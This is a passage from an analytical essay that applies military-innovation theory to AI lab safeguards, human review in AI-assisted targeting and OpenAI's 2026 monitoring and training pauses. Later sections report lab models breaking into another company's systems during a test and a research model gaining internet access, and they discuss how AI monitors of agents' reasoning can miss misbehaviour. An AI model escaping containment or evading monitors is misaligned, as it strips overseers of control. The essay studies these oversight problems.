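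The precedent suggests that a new command can last without controlling promotion if it has its own funding set in law and at least one service offers its people a real career. The Autonomous Warfare Command is only two months old and so far has neither. Even having both would not ensure that its officers upheld limits on autonomous weapons. That would also depend on what promotion boards value, and boards that counted only drones fielded would produce leaders with little patience for senior reviews.

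### Champions and their rules at AI labs

Posen and Rosen wrote about armed forces, so applying their theories to AI labs is an inference. The public evidence consists of a few well-known cases, mostly from OpenAI, where disputes have leaked more often than elsewhere.

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 resembles Posen's mechanism, because the independent directors had little direct knowledge of the company's daily work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent them a 52-page memo of complaints about Altman and voted with them to remove him. Unlike Mitchell, Sutskever had great standing, as a researcher, but he could not win the staff's support. Within days he publicly regretted his part and signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Rosen's warning about relying on outside authority seems to apply even to an insider whom colleagues admired.

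Sutskever and Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after they left. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded his team too. Both teams had the job of telling the company when to be careful, though neither was a delegation rule.

Aleksander Madry led the team behind the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework until OpenAI moved him to other work in July 2024. The framework has outlasted him and at least one later head. It had advantages over the two teams because it gave named groups a recurring task before each major release, and because journalists and regulators could ask about it. But its text changed, and the surviving version includes the exception for releases by rivals.

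Anthropic has a named officer for its Responsible Scaling Policy. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024. The policy survived the handover, unsurprisingly, since Kaplan had been involved from the start. Sixteen months later Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause development, even though Kaplan and the chief executive who had made the promise were both still there. A rule can therefore lose support when its champions change their minds, as well as when they leave. A lab that wanted the officer to resist such changes could borrow from the Navy's reactor programme and give the post a fixed term that the chief executive could not cut short.

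Rosen's remedy may work less well at a lab than in the Navy. Labs could promote engineers who catch dangerous errors, which would make careful review a sensible career choice. But labs reorganise often and can hire managers from outside, so a promotion pathway is easier to bypass. People also carry practices between companies. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI and continued his work on controlling advanced AI there.

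### Resignation and speaking out

Resignations have sometimes led AI labs to change their rules. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site *Vox* reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares and released most of them from the promise. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking labs to protect staff who warn the public about risks. In October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns.

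Resigning has had less effect where the company had already committed itself. The resignations that followed OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's Pentagon contracts did not stop either company from working with the military. The problem Kokotajlo complained about was embarrassing and easy to fix, whereas dropping a defence contract would lose a company money and political goodwill. A resignation also removes someone who would have argued for caution inside the company.

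People who stay need protection from retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, sent the company's board a memo in 2023 criticising its security. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He said the company had told him the memo was a major reason, while OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Politicians could shield Posen's mavericks because they controlled senior appointments, but a lab's board seldom decides whether a junior researcher keeps a job.

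California's SB 53 provides some of that protection. It forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The employees must have good reason to believe that their company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also let employees report anonymously within the company and send monthly updates to those who do.

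SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices that colleagues approve every change without reading it might not qualify. California's general employment law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, so it would help if the practice broke the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. It would probably not help if the company had only ignored an internal handbook, and neither law can make a manager promote an engineer who complained.

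## The capacity to carry out a new rule

A rule can have a powerful sponsor, sincere support among the staff and a career path for the people who apply it, and still fail because the organisation lacks the people, equipment or time to follow it. The best-known theory of this problem comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was later at the Pentagon during the revision of Directive 3000.09. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that whether armed forces can copy a new way of fighting depends on their adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility needed to put it to use.

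### Money and organisational capital

Horowitz uses the term "financial intensity" for the amount of money an innovation requires. It depends mainly on the price of each unit of hardware and is lower when the technology also has civilian uses.

Organisational capital is a force's stock of intangible assets for coping with change, such as its doctrine, education and training. Nobody can count it directly, so Horowitz uses three indicators, which Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes:

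- **Critical task focus** is how narrowly an organisation defines its main job, judged from its internal documents. The US Marine Corps defines its job more broadly than the Army does, so it should find change easier.
- **Experimentation** is how much the organisation spends on trying out disruptive ideas, judged from its budget.
- **Organisational age** is the number of years since the country changed its regime or lost a major war. Horowitz expects older organisations to be more rigid.

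A country that attempts an innovation should succeed if it has as much money and organisational capital as the innovation demands.

Adopting aircraft carriers takes a great deal of money and organisational change. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recounts that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. But it was the world's best operator of battleships, and it valued carriers mainly for launching planes to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had invested less in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power. Britain had ships, money and a head start, so its difficulty was organisational.

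Carrier warfare was also hard to copy, because crews have to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of the fleet, and no navy can buy that skill with the ship. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China, after twenty years of work, was only starting to become competent. Most countries never tried. They much preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at lower cost, according to a review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

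Suicide bombing is the opposite case, because it costs very little but requires a group to reorganise itself around members who will die. Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, never did.

Organisational capital is the weakest part of the theory. The Yale reviewer complains that Horowitz never properly defines it, which invites circular reasoning, as when an analyst sees a navy succeed and concludes that it must have had the capacity. Age may also be a poor measure of rigidity, since an organisation may have grown old because it adapts well. Critics of the chapter on terrorism, writing for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, think size is a better measure.

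Horowitz cautioned in 2018 that he would need to adapt the theory for AI. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it has so many uses. The theory still fits two early cases. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, threatened nobody's status, and Horowitz judged it fairly easy to introduce. The X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier, could have disrupted naval aviation, and the military did not fund its production.

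### From adopting a capability to adopting a limit

Horowitz wrote about gaining a capability, and many delegation rules restrict one, but his point about money applies to both. A limit on AI requires reviewers, logs, tests and computing power, and somebody has to bear the cost of delay. If an organisation cannot afford these, its rule will exist only on paper, whatever its leaders intend, as in the hypothetical software company with too few reviewers.

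An organisation's focus on its critical task also affects how it responds to limits. An air force run by fighter pilots is slow to invest in drones, and a lab that sees its job as releasing better models will tend to treat a safety review as an interruption. A limit can also threaten a star engineer's status by letting a reviewer stop their work.

Experimentation could help an organisation carry out a new rule, because it teaches people how to test things, which every safeguard requires. It could also hurt, because people who are used to trying ideas freely may resent having to ask permission first. Much depends on what the experiments are about, since building new agents teaches a team little about containing them.

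The prediction about age may be reversed for limits on delegation. Young organisations drop old routines more easily, but a limit has to become a routine, and old organisations are good at keeping routines. Steckler describes how the Pentagon added rules after each cost overrun or failed programme, until its culture rewarded compliance above everything else. That culture slows drone purchases, but it should make staff more likely to complete a required safety check, even if they don't always think hard about it.

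The biggest difference is motive. A navy that masters carriers gains power, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it. A lab that restricts its own agents bears the full burden of doing so, while some of the benefit goes to the public and even to competitors. Success is also hard to see. In Horowitz's account, an innovation has a "demonstration point", when its first user reveals what it can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. A limit that works produces no such event, though a failure can serve the same purpose. OpenAI announced its current containment measures after its models had broken into another company's systems.

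Horowitz does not try to explain who will want an innovation. The Yale reviewer argues that wanting something badly enough can make up for a lack of money, citing North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. A lack of capacity is therefore a good reason to expect a delegation rule to fail, though ample capacity does little to show that the rule will succeed.

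### Why organisations keep some innovations and drop others

Lopez notes in *Innovating in War* that scholars have explained the decision to adopt an innovation better than its implementation. *The Innovation Gamble*, Magula's June 2026 University of Virginia dissertation, examines why armed forces keep some peacetime innovations but reject others soon after introducing them.

Magula attributes the difference to two capacities. Integrative capacity is how much control an organisation has over its way of fighting, equipment and structure, which have to change together. Concept validation is rigorous testing of an idea before the whole force adopts it. An organisation that skips this testing or divides authority is more likely to spend heavily on a change and then spend more to undo it.

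Magula compared eight cases and found that the presence or absence of these capacities matched the outcome in every one. The table lists the cases and their later histories, which come from the general historical record.

| Innovation | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| German armoured warfare between the world wars | Germany formed its first panzer divisions in 1935 and relied on them throughout the Second World War |
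| British armoured warfare between the world wars | Britain disbanded its pioneering experimental force after about two years and had to reorganise its armoured divisions during the war |
| US Army's Pentomic division, designed for nuclear battlefields (1950s) | The Army decided to replace it after about five years |
| Marine Corps' vertical envelopment, or landing troops by helicopter (1950s) | The Marines still do it |
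| Navy's Polaris missile (1950s) | American submarines still carry its successors |
| Air Force's Atlas missile (1950s) | The Air Force retired it in 1965 but kept other land-based missiles |
| US Army's Active Defense doctrine (1976) | The Army replaced it after six years |
| US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine (1982) | The Army kept it until 1993 |

A match in all eight cases is impressive, but a scholar who knows how a case ended may more readily see careful testing in the successes. The result also depends on what counts as the innovation. Atlas was short-lived, but the idea of launching long-range missiles from American soil has lasted.

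Magula's two capacities apply to restrictions more easily than Horowitz's indicators do, because the capacities concern how an organisation introduces any change. To introduce a rule on approving AI-written code, an organisation needs someone who controls the release software, the reviewers' hours and the deadlines. A trial with one team would also reveal any shortage of reviewing time before the whole company adopted the rule.

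### Active Defense and AirLand Battle

The last two cases in the table are especially useful because the same army produced both doctrines within six years. If Vietnam counts as a lost major war, the US Army was a young organisation in the 1970s by Horowitz's measure, and it did change quickly. But this would be true for both doctrines, so the army's age cannot explain why officers accepted only the second.

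General William DePuy became the first head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command in 1973. A few months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and lost more armour in eighteen days than the US Army had in Europe. DePuy already believed that a war with the Soviet Union would be short and that an outnumbered American force would have to win the first battle. In his 1976 manual, known as Active Defense, he instructed commanders to identify the main Soviet thrust and rush units sideways from quieter sectors to meet it. A division had to concentrate six to eight battalions in a fifth of its front and avoid holding a brigade in reserve.

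According to *AirLand Battle* (Blythe, 2010), the Army's schools had traditionally written its doctrine, so the officers who had to teach it already understood and accepted it. DePuy took this job away from the Command and General Staff College, and he and two deputies wrote several chapters of the manual themselves. To publish it before he retired in 1977, his command skipped the Army's normal staff review. It was a bad time for generals to impose their ideas. In 1972, hostile audiences of officers had forced General William Westmoreland, then the Army's chief of staff, off the stage at two Army posts.

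The doctrine's hard testing came after publication, in field exercises and simulations where the attackers destroyed the defenders piece by piece. DePuy's planners had assumed a massed attack on a narrow front, but observers saw Soviet forces practise attacks along several routes four times as often. The manual also offered no way to deal with the second wave of Soviet troops. *Military Review*, an Army journal, published nearly eighty articles highly critical of some part of the doctrine. Several came from commanders who had tried to apply it along the German border and objected that the manual did not discuss winning.

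General Donn Starry had been one of those commanders, leading a corps in Germany, before he succeeded DePuy in 1977. His team's work led to AirLand Battle, which the Army published in 1982. It extended the fight deep behind the front against the follow-on waves and emphasised leadership and initiative. According to Blythe, its writers worked hard to find new ideas, consulting civilian critics and borrowing from Soviet military theory. Nyingi (2019), in *Complexity and Design Leadership*, attributes the different receptions partly to DePuy's failure to build consensus and Starry's greater skill as a leader.

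The comparison supports Magula's point about testing ideas before committing to them. Integrative capacity explains less, because both times the same command was in charge and the Army was buying the same five major weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter.

Officers may also have preferred AirLand Battle to Active Defense. TRADOC's *Active Defense gives way to AirLand Battle* (2023) reports that critics ridiculed Active Defense as contrary to the Army's historical strength in attack. AirLand Battle let officers attack again. A rule that limits AI is more like Active Defense, because it requires capable people to hold back. Consulting them early, as Starry did, should make such a rule more workable, but may not make them like it.

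Acceptance also doesn't prove that a doctrine is right. Many officers credited AirLand Battle with the quick victory over Iraq in 1991, but the Army never fought the Soviet forces it had written the doctrine to defeat.

### Eight barriers and the case for keeping some

Steckler's August 2026 study covers a wider range of obstacles to military AI, in eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, politics, industrial limits, testing requirements, the difficulty of integrating systems into units, and the time that human oversight takes. He uses autonomous drones as his main example. His evidence comes from his service as an Army aviation officer and from interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, defence companies and universities.

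This method is good for finding barriers but can't show how much delay each one causes. The groups overlap, as Steckler acknowledges, and the failed pairing of Apaches with Shadow drones appears under both culture and integration. His main comparison is with Ukraine, which is fighting for survival, pays far lower wages and uses Chinese parts that American weapons makers must avoid. Ukraine would therefore build drones faster than the United States even if their bureaucracies were identical.

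Steckler treats the warship captain's decision to delay an AI-based update as an example of poor integration, arguing that the Navy had not provided the doctrine and training the captain needed to trust the system. The story is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the update would have helped. The captain may well have been right to wait, since a crew under missile attack is poorly placed to learn how new software behaves. If ordered to install the update, the captain would still not have known whether it would help. Test results from similar conditions, practice time for the crew and a quick way to return to the old version would have given the captain better grounds for a decision.

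Steckler wants the Pentagon to remove some barriers but argues that testing and oversight serve a purpose. He points out that the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut nearly 74 per cent of its staff. Steckler would instead expand testing, with specialists who try to fool AI systems as an enemy would and anonymous channels for soldiers to report equipment that fails.

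He would also match the amount of testing to the risk. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve a drone and now takes as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told him that if a drone performs badly, "we simply stop using it". This makes sense for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but it makes much less sense for an expensive system that might attack the wrong people by itself.

The time human oversight takes also varies. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. He accepts full autonomy for tasks such as intercepting a missile headed for a city, but wants people to decide when an attack could kill civilians. He admits that it is hard to draw a line between the two.

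Steckler expects political and bureaucratic obstacles to fall first in a major war. Limits on AI that exist only as approval procedures would probably weaken with them, while limits built into the weapons and practised in training would be more likely to last.

### New units with old ideas

An armed force can have money and new units and still fail to change how it fights. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023), an excerpt from the book *Information in War*, gives the example of French radar research between the world wars. French researchers such as Pierre David ran promising experiments, but France never settled on one line of development or fitted radar into its prevailing ideas about warfare. The work became scattered, and talented people left for private companies. Britain, meanwhile, connected its radar stations to its fighter defences.

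The excerpt depicts a similar failure in 2040, when the American military services have created AI units and promoted the officers who lead them, but use the algorithms only to perfect tactics they already preferred. An earlier excerpt, *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), describes the reverse problem. General Gordon Sullivan, who led the US Army in the early 1990s, had new ideas about war in the information age but could not change the Army's structure as fast as he wanted. The 2040 scenes are fiction, so the argument depends on the historical cases.

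Jensen and colleagues would look for rewritten core manuals and new kinds of unit as signs of real change. Manuals alone are weak evidence, as the record of counterinsurgency doctrine shows, but the two signs together are more convincing. With a delegation rule, a company might similarly fund a review board and staff it well while its engineers still thought of review as paperwork to finish before a launch.

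### When AI arrives before the doctrine

Studies of military innovation usually describe armed forces taking years to make good use of a new technology. During the Cold War, for example, testing, disputes between services and slow changes in doctrine kept early laser-guided bombs in limited roles for years. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, argues that AI has shortened this lag from years to months. Units now often use a system before their force has worked out the doctrine, training and record-keeping for it. India deployed Akashteer, an AI-based air-defence network, in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for it. Ukrainian developers update Delta, a battlefield information system, within days while units use it in combat.

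Soldiers also adopt unapproved tools. Early in the war, Ukrainian troops coordinated operations through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. In September 2024 the government banned Telegram on official devices, fearing that Russia could use it to track movements and aim missiles. By then, soldiers had to break a habit to comply. Kreps recommends supplying approved tools for common tasks, which removes much of the reason to use unapproved ones.

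She also found that NATO members set different confidence thresholds for acting on AI outputs, so two allies could receive the same data and respond differently. She proposes common confidence bands. Operators might act on a high-confidence identification, send a medium-confidence one to human review and gather more information about a low-confidence one. Each recommendation would include a record of the time, the model version and the evidence. Commanders could then give several units identical data in an exercise and compare their decisions.

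The bands would be easy to follow, but only as reliable as the confidence scores. A score of 95 per cent is useful if the system is right about 95 times in 100 when it gives that score, and an enemy will try to use decoys or jamming to make the system wrong more often than its scores imply.

Kreps's examples of rapid adoption are mostly software, while the drones Steckler discusses also need factories, test ranges and trained crews. This difference may explain why her account seems to contradict his list of barriers. AI labs work almost entirely in software, so they are closer to the situation Kreps describes.

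### Whether labs can carry out their own safeguards

Horowitz's indicators suggest that AI labs should be very good at adopting AI, because they are young, have plenty of money, and mainly run experiments. But OpenAI has grown to thousands of employees, so the critics who measure rigidity by size would expect it to become less flexible.

These advantages help less with safeguards, because a person who can find a subtle flaw in an agent's work could often help build the next model instead. A lab can afford to hire such people, but it still has to keep them reviewing agents' work when a product team wants them. The Superalignment team's trouble in getting computing power suggests that even a rich company can leave a team short of resources when it has other priorities.

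Logging should be easier, because agents act through software that can record every step. Adding the details Kreps recommends would take a lab little extra work. The lab would also need people or software to examine the records, and a way to cover tools that employees adopt without permission.

Labs test their models extensively, but there is less public evidence that they test their rules before adopting them. Concept validation of a new approval rule would mean trying it with one team and measuring the delay and the number of planted faults that reviewers miss. OpenAI tests its technical barriers in a similar way, by having models try to break out of them.

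Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was more like Active Defense. The company adopted it before anyone knew how well they could measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and dropped it in 2026 after measuring them had become difficult. Anthropic had a better excuse than DePuy because the models it would have to measure did not exist when it made the promise.

Time may be the scarcest resource. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported complaints that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests for its GPT-4o model into one week and planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was giving some testers only days, compared with months for GPT-4. Both reports rely largely on unnamed sources and describe OpenAI before it introduced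 its current reviews and began holding back models that needed more time.

When new models arrive faster than reviews finish, hiring more reviewers solves only part of the problem. Suppose a lab produces a substantially new model every four weeks and one team needs six weeks for a full review. In a year, the lab produces 13 models and the team completes eight reviews. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still take six weeks. If employees received each model as soon as it was produced, they would already have been using its successor for two weeks when its review ended.

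The lab could hold each model back until it passed review. Its staff would then always work with a model at least six weeks old, which would be a serious disadvantage against competitors. But everyone who wanted the new model would have a reason to support faster reviews. If the lab doesn't hold models back, a slow review doesn't delay the product teams, so they have no reason to give up engineers to speed it up.

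Another option is to review only what has changed. This is faster, but a series of small changes can add up to a very different model, as with the weekly updates to the Army's imagined drone. Reviewers could reduce that risk by comparing each version with the last fully reviewed version rather than the one just before it.

The lab could also let employees use a new model immediately with narrow permissions, and widen them after the review. The software would have to keep the permissions narrow by default. If a team had full access from the start and depended on the model for five weeks, its manager would fight hard to keep that access, even if the reviewers found problems in the sixth.

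## Whether human review, monitoring and audits work

Officers who check the targets that an AI system proposes may have only minutes for each one, whereas a lab can argue about whether six weeks is too long to review a new model. If the system gets faster and the military adds no reviewers, the officers have even less time for each target.

### Review time in targeting

Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military, on how much targeting has sped up. Staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day before they had computer vision, which is software that recognises objects in images. Computer vision raised the figure to 1,000, and adding Claude to the Maven system raised it to 5,000.

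A simple formula gives the average time available to check each target:

review time per decision = (reviewers × hours each works) ÷ decisions

The official's figures don't include the number of reviewers. If 20 reviewers each spent ten hours a day only on reviewing, they would have 200 hours a day in total.

| Targets a day | Average review time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes |
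| 5,000 | 2.4 minutes |

Twenty is an assumed team size, but a realistic one. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 20 people using Maven at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Giving each of 5,000 targets the original two hours would require 1,000 reviewers, which would cancel much of the saving in staff.

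The calculation probably overstates the problem in one respect, because the military does not strike every target it processes. Steckler reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the 20 reviewers looked closely only at those, each reviewer would have 35 minutes per target. But somebody would still have to pick the 340 from a much longer list, and could do so in a hurry.

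The average also doesn't measure how long a proper check takes. If the software gathers the maps, images and past reports that an analyst used to look up by hand, 12 minutes may now be enough for work that once took an hour. A radar station that analysts have watched for years needs less time than a truck parked beside a market, so a sensible commander would divide the 200 hours unevenly. But reviewers get tired, targets arrive in bursts, and a junior officer with plenty of time may still lack the authority to refuse.

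### When AI chooses the evidence

More time helps only if reviewers have something to check the recommendation against. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues that reviewers may have nothing to check against if armed forces use language-model agents to combine information from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrols.

In one example, a commander tells the agent in plain language that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent decides which sensors to consult, finds that three cameras have picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing, and reports which truck is most likely to be carrying the hostage. The commander can accept or reject the answer, but the agent has already decided where to look, which details mattered and when it had enough evidence.

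Older software could not do this, because engineers had to program in advance what it should look for. Davidovic argues that the abilities that make the new agents attractive also move initiative and interpretation from people to the machine, which leaves too little for people to judge. She concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, though she considers a ban on them unrealistic.

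One objection to Davidovic's argument is that commanders have always depended on staff to choose and interpret evidence. A general in 1944 did not look at every reconnaissance photograph, but could question the analyst, knew roughly how analysts were trained, and could ask a second one to look at the same photographs. The strength of Davidovic's argument therefore depends largely on whether a reviewer can see the raw evidence, including what the agent set aside. The argument is very strong if the agent discards conflicting reports without leaving a trace, and weaker if the agent keeps them and a second analyst independently checks a sample, although that check uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

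Davidovic acknowledges it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in this direction. She knows of no public evidence, for example, that Anduril's Lattice relies on a language-model agent. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues tested how readily future officers accept bad advice from AI. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point to complete a survey, and 236 did. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 study of the public in nine countries.

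Participants had to classify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. They also learned whether the adviser had been tested extensively or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

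The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

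The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. According to the paper, they rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust of AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The paper reports 516. Its total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who kept a correct answer in those trials would have counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

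The study suggests that West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but does not claim to have proved it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove part of this difference. The three years between the surveys also matter, because far more people had used AI by 2025.

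Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they believed it was still being tested. Members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Giving reviewers a system's test record may therefore help, at least if they have learned how to use it.

Human review would be harder in a working targeting cell than in the experiment. The experiment's AI was wrong about half the time, and earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when automation is almost always right. An officer who has approved several hundred good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. The experiment also could not measure whether people overlook dangers that the AI does not flag.

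Reviewers can do great harm by distrusting a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew rejected correct information from its combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A military that trains its reviewers only to be suspicious could make such mistakes more likely.

### The school strike in Minab

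The war with Iran has also shown how hard it is to find out what AI contributed to a particular attack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, mentions "a reported link" between Anthropic and a strike on a school in Minab that caused mass civilian deaths. Its source is a comment from the panel that grades companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Nobody has publicly established what role AI played in the strike, if any, so Minab should not be cited as a proven case of automation bias.

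The index also describes Dario Amodei's response to questions about Anthropic's possible role in apparently the same attack, which reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

Amodei may be right about the red lines, but a rule that a human must decide can be met by someone who spent two minutes on the target and saw a one-line summary instead of the original images. To judge the quality of the review, an investigator would need a record of what the reviewer saw, how long they looked at it and what they could have checked. The model's supplier normally has none of this information, so the military would have to keep the records and let someone examine them.

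### What the labs told the Future of Life Institute

AI labs face a similar question about when to have a model checked, because thousands of employees may start using it before outsiders have tested it. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent nine companies a survey that included a question on whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad" internal deployment, meaning normal use by many teams. Five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

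OpenAI answered in 2026 that outside testers finished only after broad internal use had begun, the same answer it gave in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. Another company answered "before" in 2026, and one said in 2025 that it had outside tests for hacking and deceptive behaviour done before broad internal use.

Letting a few employees try a model early can reveal faults that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. Giving the model to many teams before outside testers have finished is harder to defend, because a fault could then affect a large part of the company's work. OpenAI's current rules require an internal review before staff use a model, which is an improvement, but they still leave outside testing to the stage before public release.

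Seven experts graded the companies for the index on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its own safety evaluations. They also criticised the published safety frameworks for often lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

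The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute says it has to assume their official statements are true. For example, the survey listed five elements of an emergency response, including a live drill within the past year. Z.ai ticked all five, while OpenAI and Anthropic described their arrangements in their own words or linked to documents. Counting ticks would put Z.ai first, although it has no published safety framework and scored only 0.88 overall. Z.ai may well have held the drill, but there is no way to tell from a tick how well it went.

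The institute was also unlikely to be easily satisfied, because it had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But the finding about outside tests rests on what OpenAI reported about itself, not on the institute's opinions.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI

People cannot review everything a lab's agents do, so labs also use AI to monitor them. OpenAI told the institute that its monitor for internal coding agents is a leading reasoning model running at its highest effort, and that the monitor reviews both the agents' actions and the reasoning they write for themselves.

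In August 2026 OpenAI extended this approach to training. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, writes that the new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

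That is a large expense for a company whose teams compete for processors. It is good evidence of commitment, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have spent less. The 30-minute target is less impressive, because a large team of agents could do a lot of damage before the alert arrived. The automatic halts that OpenAI described in November partly address this problem.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being accurate. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Several of the safety index's graders objected more broadly to relying on such methods, and one summed up the objection as "detection is not prevention".

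A low number of alerts does little to show that a monitor works, just as a low number of refusals does little to show that human review works. A lab can judge its monitor only by having someone try to get past it. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then extended the monitoring's coverage.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its most advanced work in 2026 because of safety concerns. The August pause was the company's first of this kind, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

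Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and would slow the development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards. Two developments led to this decision. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Then early evaluations suggested that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the threshold.

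On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the two developments had made its work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. According to 刘, some of the paused work had resumed, but the largest planned training run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the new safeguards.

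The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines on safety cases for training. By November, it had cut frontier training off from the live internet and built the central system for halting jobs.

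OpenAI imposed both pauses on itself. Sam Altman announced the August one and said the company would act whenever it felt capabilities were advancing faster than safety. The company's leaders, who can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, also decide when to start again.

### Did a rule cause the pauses?

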